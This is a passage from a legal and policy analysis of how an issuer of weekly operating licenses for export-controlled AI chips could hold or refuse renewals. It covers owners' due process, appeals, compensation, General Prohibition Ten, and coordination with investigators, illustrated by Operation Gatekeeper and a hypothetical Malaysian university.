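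Lost business alone is not enough to support a due process claim. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. DOD* (2026), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit rejected such a claim by DJI, a Chinese drone maker that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. DJI had lost some customers but remained the market leader.

Courts often use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide what procedure an owner is due. According to Mermelstein, a lawyer with Missouri's public defender, the test weighs the private interests at stake and the value of added procedures against the burden those procedures put on the government. In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court let the government stop disability benefits before a full hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it had required a hearing before the government stopped welfare payments, because recipients might have nothing else to live on.

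The owner's private interest in a chip is mostly the $50 a day it earns in the earlier examples. The issuer could repay that income later, so most owners are more like the disability claimant than the welfare recipient, although a small cloud company might go bankrupt before it was repaid.

Added procedures are valuable because mistakes are common. In the million-chip example, 9,900 of the 19,400 chips that failed one test were lawful. If owners could clear 60% of those lawful chips with invoices and repair records, reading their replies would free 5,940 chips.

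The government's interest depends on whether the decision is a hold or a permanent refusal. Suppose the issuer gave owners five days' notice before a hold:

- benefit to lawful owners = 9,900 × 5 × $50 ≈ $2.5 million
- harm from diverted chips = 9,500 × 5 × $100 ≈ $4.8 million

On these numbers, the issuer should impose the hold first and hear the owner afterward, but before any permanent refusal. The hold will already have stopped the diverted chips, so the government loses almost nothing by hearing the owner before it decides.

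In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), the Supreme Court let Massachusetts suspend a driver's license without a prior hearing after the driver refused a breath test, because he could get a hearing promptly afterward. Placing a hold on the chips of an owner who refuses an inspection would closely resemble that suspension.

Keeping even the hold secret would gain an issuer a few days at most, because the owner will notice when the next license doesn't arrive. A warning could still give a smuggler time to prepare for an inspection. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed officials to seize a yacht without warning, since its holder could have sailed it away. That argument is weaker for chips, because a chip whose license is running out will stop working wherever someone takes it.

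### Seeing the evidence

*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) is the main case on what the government must show an owner. Ralls, a US company with Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon. President Obama ordered Ralls to give them up after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign purchases for security risks. According to *Landmark CFIUS Ruling in Ralls Case* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government first had to notify Ralls and let it see and rebut the unclassified evidence.

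Ralls had already met with CFIUS and submitted its own evidence. vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* explains that this wasn't enough because Ralls did not know which concerns it had to answer. A chip owner would have the same problem if it could submit documents but was told only that its chips "failed verification".

The Ralls ruling has limits. It lets the government withhold classified evidence, and a commentary on JD Supra stresses that Ralls already owned the wind farms when the review began. Someone who has paid for chips is in a similar position, but a buyer who hasn't completed the purchase has a weaker claim.

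The D.C. Circuit's *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) applied the same rule to another company on the Pentagon's list. Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, succeeded where DJI had failed because it argued that the listing legally excluded it from certain government contracts. The government said that advance notice might help companies hide their ownership, but the court replied that delaying notice requires a "particularized" reason, and the government had given none for Hesai. Hesai also did not have to show that its reply would have changed the result.

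Hesai won in court but stayed on the list, because the court sent the case back to the Pentagon and left the designation in force while the Pentagon corrected its procedure. If a court did the same for a chip owner, the owner's chips could stay idle even after it won.

Secret evidence is harder to deal with. In DJI's case, the Pentagon blacked out one part of its explanation except for the heading. The trial court supplied its own reasons in place of the missing ones, and the D.C. Circuit ruled that the trial court could not do so. The trial judge may now read the classified version and decide whether DJI or its lawyers can see any of it.

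An owner whose chips are reported missing can often rebut secret evidence without seeing it. If an informant says that 200 chips are in Shenzhen, the owner can have those chips sign a cryptographic challenge in front of an inspector in Malaysia. An owner accused of having a hidden Chinese parent company has no such proof, so the issuer should have to give the owner at least a summary of the evidence.

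### How long owners can wait

In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), two women had lent their cars to people whom police then arrested for drug offenses. Police seized the cars, and Alabama began forfeiture cases 10 and 13 days later. The women wanted an earlier hearing on whether the state could keep the cars while those cases were pending. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the Constitution requires a timely forfeiture hearing but not a separate preliminary one. It declined to apply the *Mathews* test because its forfeiture decisions since *Mathews* had already settled the question.

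A long delay can still count as timely. The ABA Journal's *No separate hearing required when police seize cars loaned to drivers* refers to a four-factor test from *United States v. $8,850* (1983). Courts consider the length of the delay, the reason for it, whether the owner asked for a hearing, and whether the delay harmed the owner's case. The court in that case accepted a delay of 18 months, which is 30% of the life of a chip that works for five years.

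Support for *Culley* may be weaker than the vote suggests. Justices Gorsuch and Thomas joined the majority but criticized some modern forfeiture practices (Febus, Azadian and Duffy, *High Court Ruling Leaves Chance For Civil Forfeiture Reform*, 2024).

*Barry v. Barchi* (1979), a stricter case, may fit a hold better. New York suspended a horse trainer's license for 15 days after a drug test on one of his horses. The state could take up to 30 days after a hearing to decide, so he might have served the whole suspension before getting an answer. The Supreme Court allowed the immediate suspension but found the lack of a prompt hearing unconstitutional. By the same reasoning, an owner needs a way to contest a 14-day hold well before it ends.

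### Owners who did nothing wrong

In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court let Michigan take a car that a married couple owned together because the husband had sex with a prostitute in it. The wife did not know he had used the car this way, but the Court held, five to four, that the Constitution did not entitle her to keep her share of the car or to be paid for that share.

In 2000, Congress gave many innocent owners a defense against forfeiture. Under 18 U.S.C. 983(d), someone who owned the property at the time of the offense can keep it by proving that they did not know about the offense, or that they did all they reasonably could to stop the misuse once they found out. Someone who acquired the property later must have paid for it in good faith, with no reasonable cause to believe that it was subject to forfeiture. The statute excludes several kinds of forfeiture, including those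 under a 1917 law on illegal exports of arms and some other goods.

Neither rule directly governs a refused renewal, because the government does not take ownership of the chip. Forfeiture also depends mainly on who was at fault, while an issuer needs to know who will use the chip next. Suppose a leasing company rents 80 chips to a customer who smuggles them to China. The company is innocent, but the chips should still stop working. Its innocence should matter when it recovers the chips and asks for new licenses, or when it asks for compensation.

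### Limits on going to court

These constitutional protections may not cover most owners of diverted chips. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), the Supreme Court said that foreign citizens and organizations outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution. Ralls was a US company with property in Oregon, and Hesai sued together with its US subsidiary. A Malaysian data center company with no US business would struggle to rely on either case, and buying Nvidia chips may not be enough of a connection to the United States.

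US owners face a different obstacle, because the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section on export controls, 50 U.S.C. 4821, exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The APA sets basic rules for federal agencies and lets people challenge their decisions in court. The exemption doesn't cover civil penalties or rules against foreign boycotts. In its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), BIS cited the exemption when it postponed a rule without asking for public comment.

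Under section 558 of the APA, someone who applies in time to renew a license for a continuing activity normally keeps the old license until the agency decides. This rule would have been very useful to chip owners, but BIS is exempt from it. Even if BIS had to follow it, a chip would still halt when its license ran down to zero, unless the issuer sent it a short license.

The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how little review remains. BIS had put a spinning mill in Xinjiang on the Entity List for using forced labor, which the mill denied. Since the APA did not apply, the mill had to argue that BIS had plainly broken a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. The court called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass" and refused to block the listing. An owner who says that the issuer confused two serial numbers is alleging an ordinary factual mistake,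 which would fall far short of that standard.

The constitutional claim in *Ralls* went ahead even though the law barred courts from reviewing the president's decision itself. A US owner might therefore persuade a court to make BIS disclose its evidence, but not to decide whether BIS had interpreted it correctly.

Congress could provide fuller judicial review. Under the U.S. Code's *Judicial review* section for ocean thermal energy plants, anyone harmed by a decision to renew, suspend or end a license has 60 days to seek review in the D.C. Circuit. Congress could include a similar section in a law creating a separate issuer of chip licenses.

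European Union law gives foreigners more protection. In 2001, the EU froze the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because he was on a United Nations terrorism list. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in his favor in 2008, holding that the EU could freeze assets without warning but then had to give him the reasons and a chance to reply. In a second judgment in 2013, it held that judges must check whether at least one of the reasons has enough factual support and may not rely on evidence the authorities refuse to show the court.

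If an EU body signed operating licenses, a Malaysian owner could probably get a court to examine the facts, which *Changji* rules out in most US cases. But Kadi's litigation lasted about 12 years, and even a case that took a tenth of that time would use up about a quarter of a chip's five-year life. Owners need a quick review within the licensing system, with courts for the disputes that review doesn't resolve.

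### Compensation

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that this covers personal property such as raisins, but that case involved physically handing over the goods. An owner who is refused a license keeps the chip, so a court would probably treat the refusal as a restriction on use. It would then weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when buying, and the character of the government's action.

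The owner would lose nearly all of the chips' economic value. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court found no taking when a law banned the sale of eagle feathers, partly because the owners could still keep and display them. Keeping 2,000 disabled processors would be of little use to their owner.

The owner's expectations would probably decide the case. Someone who bought a chip knowing that it needed weekly licenses got what they paid for. *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) supports this view. Creditors had gained court claims on frozen Iranian assets, but only under a government license that the president could revoke. When he canceled the claims, the Supreme Court found that the creditors had lost nothing they were entitled to keep. The strongest claim would come from a US owner whose chips worked without licenses until the government required a firmware update.

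Foreign owners would again struggle. In *Atamirzayeva v. United States* (2008), a woman said local authorities had demolished her cafeteria beside the US embassy in Tashkent at the embassy's request. A federal appeals court rejected her claim because she had no substantial connection to the United States.

Congress could still compensate owners whose chips were wrongly stopped, and it might cost very little. If all 9,900 lawful chips in the million-chip example stayed off for a full 14 days, compensation at $50 per chip per day would total $6.93 million, which a fee of about $7 per licensed chip would cover. The payments would also give the issuer a reason to release lawful chips early.

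Sales contracts could settle much of the rest. US law usually implies a promise that the seller has good title, but a refusal to license the chips does not affect title, so a buyer should ask for an explicit promise that the issuer will license them. The contract could require a refund if the issuer refuses because of something that happened before the sale. It could also specify who must forward notices to lenders and tenants. But a sales contract cannot make the issuer sign a license, and a buyer cannot collect a refund from a dealer who has disappeared.

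### Existing appeal routes

BIS already has three routes for contesting its decisions, set out in the eCFR's *Temporary denials*, BIS's *Appeals and Judicial Review* and the Entity List procedures that BIS publishes:

| Decision | Deadline to contest it | Who decides | Time allowed | Effect in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary denial order | None | A judge recommends, a senior Commerce official decides | 10 working days, then 5 more | Order stays in force |
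| Most licensing decisions | 45 days | The same official or a delegate | A "reasonable time" | Decision stands unless the official suspends it |
| Entity List entry | None | A committee of up to five departments | 30 days once members receive the request | Entry stays in force |

Appeals against temporary denial orders are the fastest, and should take about three weeks under the rules. The judge normally decides from written documents without a hearing. For example, BIS issued an order against Alexey Sumchenko in June 2024 and had rejected his appeal by the end of September, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Denies Temporary Denial Order Appeal Involving Alleged Russia Export Violations* (2024). To renew an order, BIS must ask at least 20 days before it expires, and the respondent can object until seven days before expiry.

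Leaving the Entity List is harder than getting onto it. The committee can add a company by majority vote but can remove one only unanimously. One dissenting department can therefore keep a company on the list, unless a department that favors removal takes the matter to a higher body. The company cannot appeal the committee's decision. BIS says that it reviews each removal request before the 30 days begin and that the restrictions continue until it publishes the removal. Some requests succeed, and BIS has published a rule removing one person after such a request.

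If BIS issued operating licenses without writing new rules, a refusal would probably fall under the middle row of the table. With weekly licenses, all the owner's chips could be off for five weeks before the 45-day deadline, and nobody would have to decide the appeal by a set date.

In all three routes, the final decision stays within the government departments that run the controls. Other licensing systems are only partly better. The Commerce Department gives operators of private Earth-imaging satellites 21 days to appeal and then a hearing before an officer, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative appeal procedures*. Someone refused renewal of an explosives license can go before an administrative law judge, but the judge only advises ATF, which issues the license.

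### A procedure for chips

A chip procedure could take its speed from the temporary denial rules and its disclosure from *Ralls*, and add a reviewer whose decision binds the issuer:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The issuer imposes the hold and sends notice |
| Up to 5 | The owner replies, and the issuer answers within two days |
| 10 | Inspectors finish and send the owner their findings |
| 13 | The owner responds to the findings |
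| 14 | The issuer decides on each device ID and gives written reasons |
| Up to 35 | The owner may appeal |
| 14 days after the appeal | An independent reviewer decides |
| One day later | The issuer sends new licenses if the owner has won |

The notice should list every device ID, the suspected date of diversion, the unclassified evidence and what would clear the chips, because an owner can hardly respond to a notice that says only "export violation". For example, it might say that 40 serial numbers appeared in a shipping record from Shenzhen and that the owner can answer by having those chips sign a challenge on site.

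Notice sent by email may go to the wrong person, because many chips will have changed hands. The issuer can solve this by including the notice in its response to the next renewal request. Whoever is running the chip will then see it, even if they are an unrecorded buyer. Anyone who can make the chip sign a challenge should be allowed to reply to the notice. Lenders and leasing companies could register their interest in particular device IDs and receive copies of it. The operator should have to warn its tenants.

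Weekly licenses give owners some time to respond before all their chips stop. If licenses expire evenly over the week and the owner replies on the first day, the issuer answers on day 2, when only about 29% of the chips have stopped. An owner who takes the full five days to reply gets an answer on day 7, when all the chips have stopped.

Owners should also be able to ask the independent reviewer for one-day licenses during the hold and get an answer within three days. This would deal with the problem in *Barry v. Barchi*. The reviewer should usually grant them if the chips are at an approved site and inspectors can reach them, but missing chips should stay off.

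The reviewer should not work for the investigators, and should be able to read classified evidence and share it with a lawyer who has a security clearance. Hearings could be held by video, since a small firm in Penang may not be able to afford a trip to Washington. If three bodies sign licenses jointly, their rules must make the reviewer's decision binding on all of them. Otherwise, one of them could still refuse to sign after an owner wins the appeal.

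Reinstating a chip requires only a new license, but the issuer should also correct the revocation list and compensate the owner for the lost days. An owner who appeals on day 14 and wins would have its chips reinstated by day 29, after losing at most $1,450 per chip. Waiting until day 35 to appeal raises the maximum loss to $2,500 per chip.

Some owners will miss every deadline because they bought the chip later or were never told. They should be able to reopen the case whenever they can produce the chip and new evidence. Repeating the same arguments should not be enough, or smugglers could tie up the reviewers with repeat appeals.

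### A university with used servers

Suppose a university in Malaysia pays a local dealer $2.4 million for 20 used servers with 160 H100s. The dealer got them from a company that had imported them for its own data center. The sale took place after BIS's November 2026 rule, so it needed a US license, but nobody applied for one. Investigators later discover that the importer sold its whole order, some of it to China, and the issuer puts every chip in the order on hold.

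The university learns of this when its servers request new licenses. On day 2 the university replies with the invoice, the bank transfer and a signed challenge from each chip. On day 4 the issuer switches all 160 chips to one-day licenses. By then about 91 chips have stopped, and the university has lost roughly 183 chip-days, worth about $9,100. A full 14-day stop would have cost up to $112,000.

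An inspector finds all the chips in the university's computer science building on day 10, so they are not in China. They still count as diverted because the sale had no license. A rule that refused every diverted chip would shut these chips down, even though the university did nothing wrong.

The issuer should instead keep renewing the licenses while the university asks BIS to approve the transfer. The university has its own reason to ask, since the EAR forbid anyone to use an item they know was exported illegally. Under Section 764.5, a person who reports a violation can request permission to keep dealing with the item. If BIS does not object to the university as a user, the chips can stay on and the investigators can pursue the importer.

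BIS might have a good reason to say no, for example if the university is sharing the servers with a Chinese military institute. The issuer should then refuse renewal. The university could ask the reviewer to check the facts about the institute, but it could not expect the reviewer to overrule BIS on whether such an institute should have access to H100s.

If BIS refuses for a reason the university could not have known, the dealer should cover the $2.4 million loss, provided it is still in business. If it isn't, any refund should depend on whether the university asked the issuer about the chips before buying them. If the issuer confirmed that it would license these chips to the university, it should refund the price. If the university never asked, and bought from a dealer who was charging a third of the market price and wouldn't give the serial numbers, it should get nothing.

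## Working with investigators, sanctions and penalties

Refusing to renew a chip's operating license stops the chip from running without punishing anyone. The US already has several ways to punish the people behind a diversion or cut off their supplies, but almost none of them affects a chip already running abroad.

### What the US can already do

The fastest action the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can take is against an export license. BIS's *§ 750.8 Revocation or suspension of licenses* allows it to stop a shipment at any stage and order a ship or plane that has already left to return or unload at a port on the way. BIS does not have to find a violation first. Bureau of Industry and Security (2011) amended the rule to make clear that it could also revoke a license for other reasons, including foreign policy. Revoking a license does not recover chips the buyer already has.

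The standard terms in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 764* bar a person named in a denial order from taking part in any transaction involving US-controlled exports. They also bar anyone else from supplying that person or servicing their US equipment. The Entity List is narrower and mainly restricts what others may ship to the listed company.

Someone who willfully breaks the export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The 2018 statute caps a civil penalty at $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and inflation adjustments had raised the $300,000 to $374,474 by January 2025. For large orders, the cap is twice the transaction value. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) cites a smuggler who reportedly handled an order of 2,400 H100s worth $120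 million. The maximum civil penalty for that sale would be $240 million.

| Measure | Whom it reaches | Effect on a chip already running abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending or revoking an export license | The exporter and anyone relying on the license | None |
| Temporary or full denial order | The named person and their suppliers | Cuts off repairs and parts from anyone who obeys |
| Entity List | Suppliers of the listed company | Makes replacements harder to buy |
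| Civil penalty | Anyone with money or business the US can reach | None |
| Prosecution | People the US can arrest or extradite | None |
| Seizure and forfeiture | Whoever holds the goods | Stops the chip, if officials can get to it |

Only seizing a diverted chip stops its use, and US agents cannot seize one in Shenzhen. Grunewald and Fist report that Chinese law and a US-China agreement limit BIS investigations inside China.

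### General Prohibition Ten

One existing rule still applies to a chip after it has been diverted. General Prohibition Ten, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 736.2 General prohibitions and determination of applicability*, forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, store, use "or otherwise service" a controlled item if they know that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it.

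BIS relied on this rule after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. That March, it published a list of aircraft that had flown to Russia and warned that refueling, repairing or supplying parts for any of them could violate General Prohibition Ten. BIS later expanded the list to 157 aircraft. International Trade Insights' *BIS Signals Aggressive Enforcement Approach to Russia Related EAR Violations* (2022) notes that the prohibition applies even to items BIS has not announced, if the person dealing with them knows of the violation.

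Russian airlines kept flying many of these aircraft within Russia. The prohibition deters suppliers who worry about US law, but an airline can get fuel and some parts from suppliers who don't. Someone running smuggled chips today needs even less from suppliers, since a working GPU may go years without a repair. An operating license would change this, because the chip would need a new license every week that only the issuer can supply.

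### Would renewing the license be illegal?

If signing a new operating license counts as servicing the chip, an issuer that knows about a diversion would have to refuse.

The aircraft list supports the argument. A chip can't compute without a license, just as a plane can't fly without fuel, so renewing a license looks a lot like refueling. However, the standard denial order defines servicing as "installation, maintenance, repair, modification or testing", and renewing a license by signing a file is not clearly any of these. But that definition applies only to one paragraph of the order, and BIS treated refueling as covered by General Prohibition Ten even though the definition doesn't mention it.

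The issuer might also break the rules by helping the chip's holder, who is forbidden to knowingly use an illegally exported chip. Part 764 separately forbids anyone to "permit, or approve" a prohibited act. An operating license permits the use of a chip, so issuing one for an illegally exported chip seems to fall under this wording, even if signing the license doesn't count as servicing the chip.

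A December 2024 rule on software keys is more specific. According to CustomsMobile's *§ 734.19*, a key that renews a license to use hardware needs the same export authorization as the hardware. An operating license matches that description closely. Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Export Controls on Software License Keys* explains that BIS classifies such a key under the software category that corresponds to the hardware. If BIS would not let Nvidia ship an H100 to a buyer in Shenzhen, the issuer would need permission to send that buyer a renewal. A chipmaker might try to rely on the rule's exception for keys that unlock dormant features, but an operating license controls whether the chip works at all.

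The software key rule could be too strict on an honest issuer. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving knowledge, so an issuer that unknowingly renewed the licenses of 2,000 diverted chips every week for a year might have committed 104,000 violations. The issuer would have a defense if it sent the licenses to the registered owner in Malaysia and the owner forwarded them to China, because the owner would have made the illegal transfer. BIS should still exempt renewals that an issuer signs in good faith.

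Under the same rule, if a chip left the US without needing an export license and its owner is later added to the Entity List, every new key for that chip needs an export license from then on. If Megaspeed's chips had used weekly operating licenses, any that fell under this rule could have stopped working within a week of the company's listing, including chips nobody had diverted. The listing would have shut down chips across the company without anyone weighing the harm to tenants. BIS could avoid this by stating in each listing whether the issuer may keep renewing operating licenses for the company's existing chips.

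There is a good case that a chipmaker or a private issuer has a legal duty to refuse. That duty matters much less if BIS is the issuer, because BIS can authorize what the rules otherwise forbid. The statute's ban on servicing, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, applies "unless valid authorization is obtained".

The duty under General Prohibition Ten begins only when the issuer has knowledge as the EAR defines it. An issuer with weaker evidence could still use a hold. It could not protect itself by ignoring signs of diversion, because BIS advises companies to watch for "red flags", abnormal circumstances that suggest a wrong destination or user.

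A strict duty would also cover chips that should keep running. The university with used servers bought chips that someone had sold without a license, and once the issuer knew this, each renewal might be a violation. Even a mistake on an export filing breaks the rules, although BIS asks only for notification when nothing else is wrong. BIS could solve most of these problems with one general authorization that lets an issuer renew licenses while BIS reviews a good-faith owner's request, an owner moves essential work, or prosecutors finish a covert inquiry.

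Refunds may also need permission. International Trade Insights reads General Prohibition Ten as barring refunds connected with the listed aircraft, so a dealer who owes a buyer $2.4 million for refused chips should check with BIS before paying.

### Operation Gatekeeper

On December 8, 2025, federal prosecutors in Houston announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into a network that smuggled Nvidia chips. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them.

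More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped fund the scheme. The Wire China describes one example from the court documents. In mid-January 2025, Hao Global received $1.5 million from a company called Fortune Global, and two days afterward Hsu put down the same sum with the computer maker Lenovo as a deposit on $55.6 million worth of Nvidia hardware. Bank records like these can show who really paid for an order, which a license issuer could not learn from the chips.

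The case moved in stages:

- **May 2025:** agents arrested Hsu, as KEDT (2025) reports.
- **October 10:** Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty, while the case remained sealed.
- **November 28:** agents arrested Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia company owned by a Chinese IT firm.
- **December 3:** agents arrested Fanyue "Tom" Gong, who owned a New York technology company.
- **December 8:** prosecutors made the operation public and said the government had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

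Hsu agreed to cooperate and could receive a shorter sentence in return, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China*. When prosecutors announced the operation, he was free on bond and faced up to 10 years in prison, with sentencing set for February 18, 2026. Yuan and Gong were in custody on charges that were still allegations. Yuan faced up to 20 years and Gong up to 10.

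Even if all of the $50 million the government seized came from Hsu's scheme and none of it was cash, the seizures would cover less than a third of the $160 million in his case. Some of the chips reached China, and nothing in the announcement suggests that anyone recovered or disabled them.

Fines would do little to close the gap. Hao Global faced a maximum fine of twice the gross gain from the offense, but the US attorney, Nicholas Ganjei, called it a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources", KEDT reports.

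Operating licenses might have stopped the chips in China, but the timing would have been difficult. About six months passed between Hsu's arrest and Yuan's. If 2,000 of the smuggled chips were H100s, letting them run that long would have allowed 360,000 chip-days of computing, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, slightly more than the EU's systemic-risk threshold. But stopping them in May could have warned others in the network.

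The suspects may have been alerted anyway, when some of the goods were detained. Prosecutors allege that after officials detained them, Yuan directed discussions about what story his company could tell to get them back. If he did, those discussions also gave prosecutors evidence against the suspects.

### When to refuse

An issuer can refuse at once, keep the chips on short licenses while investigators work, or renew as usual and refuse on the day of the arrests. Suppose 2,000 diverted chips have weekly licenses and investigators need 60 days to prepare:

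| Approach | Average running time | Computing done | What a suspect would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse at once | 3.5 days | 7,000 chip-days | Chips stop within a week |
| One-day licenses, then refuse | 60.5 days | 121,000 chip-days | Licenses suddenly get shorter |
| Weekly licenses, then refuse | 63.5 days | 127,000 chip-days | Nothing until the arrests |
| Weekly licenses that all end on the day of the arrests | 60 days | 120,000 chip-days | Shorter licenses in the last week |

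One-day licenses are a poor choice for a covert inquiry. They save about 5% of the computing and would alert anyone who checks how long a license lasts. They are useful during an open hold because the owner already knows about the investigation.

One-day renewals would reduce the chips' running time by more if the usual license lasted 90 days. The chips would run for 65 days on average, compared with 105 days with normal renewals. But a change from 90 days to one would be even more noticeable. An issuer could hide the short licenses by also giving them to some lawful owners at random, though this would make those owners more vulnerable to network failures.

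The main choice is therefore between refusing at once and waiting for the arrests. In this example, waiting allows another 120,000 chip-days of use. If an undiscovered chip would otherwise run for another 700 days, the inquiry has to find about 170 more diverted chips to make up for the wait. If it has only a one-in-four chance of finding any, it has to find about 690 when it succeeds. The delay could easily be justified if the target is a smuggler who is still ordering thousands of chips, but probably not if it is a dealer who made one sale and closed the business.

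Waiting to revoke the license does little to help investigators if everyone involved is in China and no arrest is likely. It also helps little once prosecutors have published an indictment or officials have seized part of the order, because the suspects already know about the investigation.

A workable order of steps would be:

1. The issuer copies and secures its records before it changes anything.
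2. It sends BIS the device IDs and asks whether anyone is already investigating.
3. Prosecutors have two days to request a delay. The issuer keeps renewing as usual during that time.
4. If they don't request one, the issuer imposes a hold and notifies the owner.
5. If they do, BIS authorizes the renewals in writing for 30 days, with one possible extension.
6. On the day of the arrests, the issuer stops renewing and sends the device IDs to foreign authorities.

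The written authorization in step 5 protects an issuer that knowingly renews licenses for diverted chips. The delay has a time limit because prosecutors nearly always have a reason to wait a little longer, and they don't bear the consequences of the extra computing. Because the chips keep working during a covert delay, an owner who turns out to be innocent loses nothing, and the rules on notice and appeal can wait until the hold begins.

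A hold notice can prevent an honest company from getting credit for coming forward. BIS treats voluntary disclosure of a violation as a reason for leniency, but under Part 764 the disclosure counts only if it arrives before the government learns the same facts from another source and opens an inquiry. A data center that first learns of diverted chips from the notice will usually be too late to qualify. BIS could give such companies a short period, perhaps the 14 days of the hold, in which a full account still counts in their favor.

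### Preserving evidence

Renewal requests would be useful evidence. If 2,000 diverted chips each send a signed license request every week, the issuer receives 2,000 records a week showing that the chips were working and who asked for the licenses. The network addresses may point to the next company in the chain, although a careful smuggler would route the requests through another country. Most of this information stops arriving after the issuer refuses to renew the licenses.

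The issuer should save the requests, attestation reports and earlier licenses before refusing a license, and publish a hash of them in its tamper-evident log, because a defense lawyer will ask whether the issuer could have altered them. Courts sometimes exclude key evidence, as EconoTimes found in one of five US prosecutions over Nvidia chips that it reviewed.

Refusing a license stops the AI chip but leaves the rest of the server running. The server's disks may hold customer names, training data and messages, which a suspect can still erase after seeing the chips stop. If investigators can enter the site, they should copy the disks before the chips stop or on the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* lists subpoenas, staff interviews, forensic copies of devices and notices to preserve documents among the usual early steps in an export investigation.

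Seized chips that have lost power may need a new license before investigators can test them. The issuer could sign one short-term license per chip for the laboratory and record the reason. Without that record, the defense might cite the new license as evidence that the issuer thought the chip was lawful.

An owner's replies can become evidence against it. Part 764 forbids making false statements to BIS during an investigation, directly or through another person. A false inventory sent to a private issuer could break this rule if the issuer passes it on to BIS. Even a truthful answer may expose a company's manager to criminal charges, so the hold notice should say that prosecutors might see the reply.

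### Who can tell whom

Each party has a different part of the evidence. The issuer knows which chips are active, BIS has the export filings, prosecutors can obtain bank records, and foreign customs officers know what crossed their border. Morrison Foerster notes that civil and criminal export investigations often run at the same time, with BIS handling the civil case and the Justice Department the criminal one.

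Grand jury secrecy generally stops prosecutors from sharing what witnesses tell a grand jury, and the 2018 statute restricts the release of information from export license applications. But an issuer doesn't need the case file to act. A request to leave 2,000 device IDs unchanged for 30 days, with BIS's authorization, would be enough for a delay. A shipping record that matches the IDs would usually be enough for a hold.

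The issuer should also send information to investigators. If chips from six unrelated buyers request licenses through one network address, the pattern may be evidence of a single smuggling group. The issuer should report it without waiting for proof that any one chip was diverted.

The US has few people abroad to follow up on detected diversions. Grunewald and Fist counted six BIS export control officers covering East, South and Southeast Asia, and report that BIS had only two Mandarin speakers as of May 2024. Congress has since raised BIS's budget by 23% for fiscal year 2026, with several million dollars reserved for semiconductor enforcement, according to Morrison Foerster.

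Foreign police also need evidence of a crime under their own law, such as the false declarations that Singapore's police were investigating in the Megaspeed case. An issuer could have told those police within a day whether the servers' chips had requested licenses since leaving Singapore, and from which network addresses.

The issuer could let foreign customs agencies check individual chips without giving them the whole revocation list. An officer who finds a crate of GPUs in Penang could switch one on, have it sign a challenge and learn within minutes whether the issuer wants it held. The officer would not need to know the suspect's or informant's name.

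China opposes the export controls, so it is unlikely to help with investigations, sanctions or penalties. An issuer could stop a chip in China without that help, which is probably the biggest practical difference between refusing a license and the existing measures.

### Settlements and returned chips

Most companies accused of export violations would rather settle than go to trial, and a settlement could require them to return the chips. BIS already makes returns fairly easy, since someone who has disclosed an illegal export only needs to notify BIS before returning the item to the US. Most other dealings with the item require permission.

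The aircraft list produced a similar result. After BIS published it, several companies reported possible violations and asked for permission to deal with their planes. BIS let 12 aircraft leave Russia and then took them off the list, according to JD Supra's *Russia Ukraine Update as of April 1*. The companies had reason to cooperate because the listing had made the planes hard to use elsewhere.

A chip that has been refused a license can't work at all, so it would put its holder under more pressure than a listed plane would. Suppose a Malaysian company has 2,000 diverted H100s that cost $100 million. BIS could propose a $40 million penalty and suspend $30 million of it if the chips are returned within 60 days. Part 764 allows BIS to suspend a penalty during a probation period and collect it if the company breaks the conditions.

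The settlement should list every device ID, and an inspector should have each returned chip sign a challenge to prove its identity. If only 1,900 of 2,000 chips arrive, the issuer keeps the other 100 on its revocation list and BIS collects part of the suspended penalty. Without this test, the company could return broken or relabeled chips and keep the working ones for spare parts or for someone trying to defeat the license check.

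Morrison Foerster describes two settlements that show how much money BIS can obtain from a company with a business to protect. In July 2025, a US maker of chip design software accepted a $95 million administrative penalty and $45 million in forfeitures over exports to a Chinese company on the Entity List. In January 2026, a European company paid $1.5 million because its Chinese subsidiary had transferred chipmaking equipment within China to a listed factory. The second case resembles a sale of AI chips in place and shows that BIS will penalize a transfer that never crosses a border.

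### How much deterrence refusal would add

The threat of refusal would mainly deter buyers. Suppose a smuggled chip has 90-day licenses and a useful life of five years, or about 20 license periods. In each period there is a chance q that the issuer discovers the diversion, after which the chip finishes its current license and stops. The average number of periods it runs is:

(1 − (1 − q)<sup>20</sup>) ÷ q

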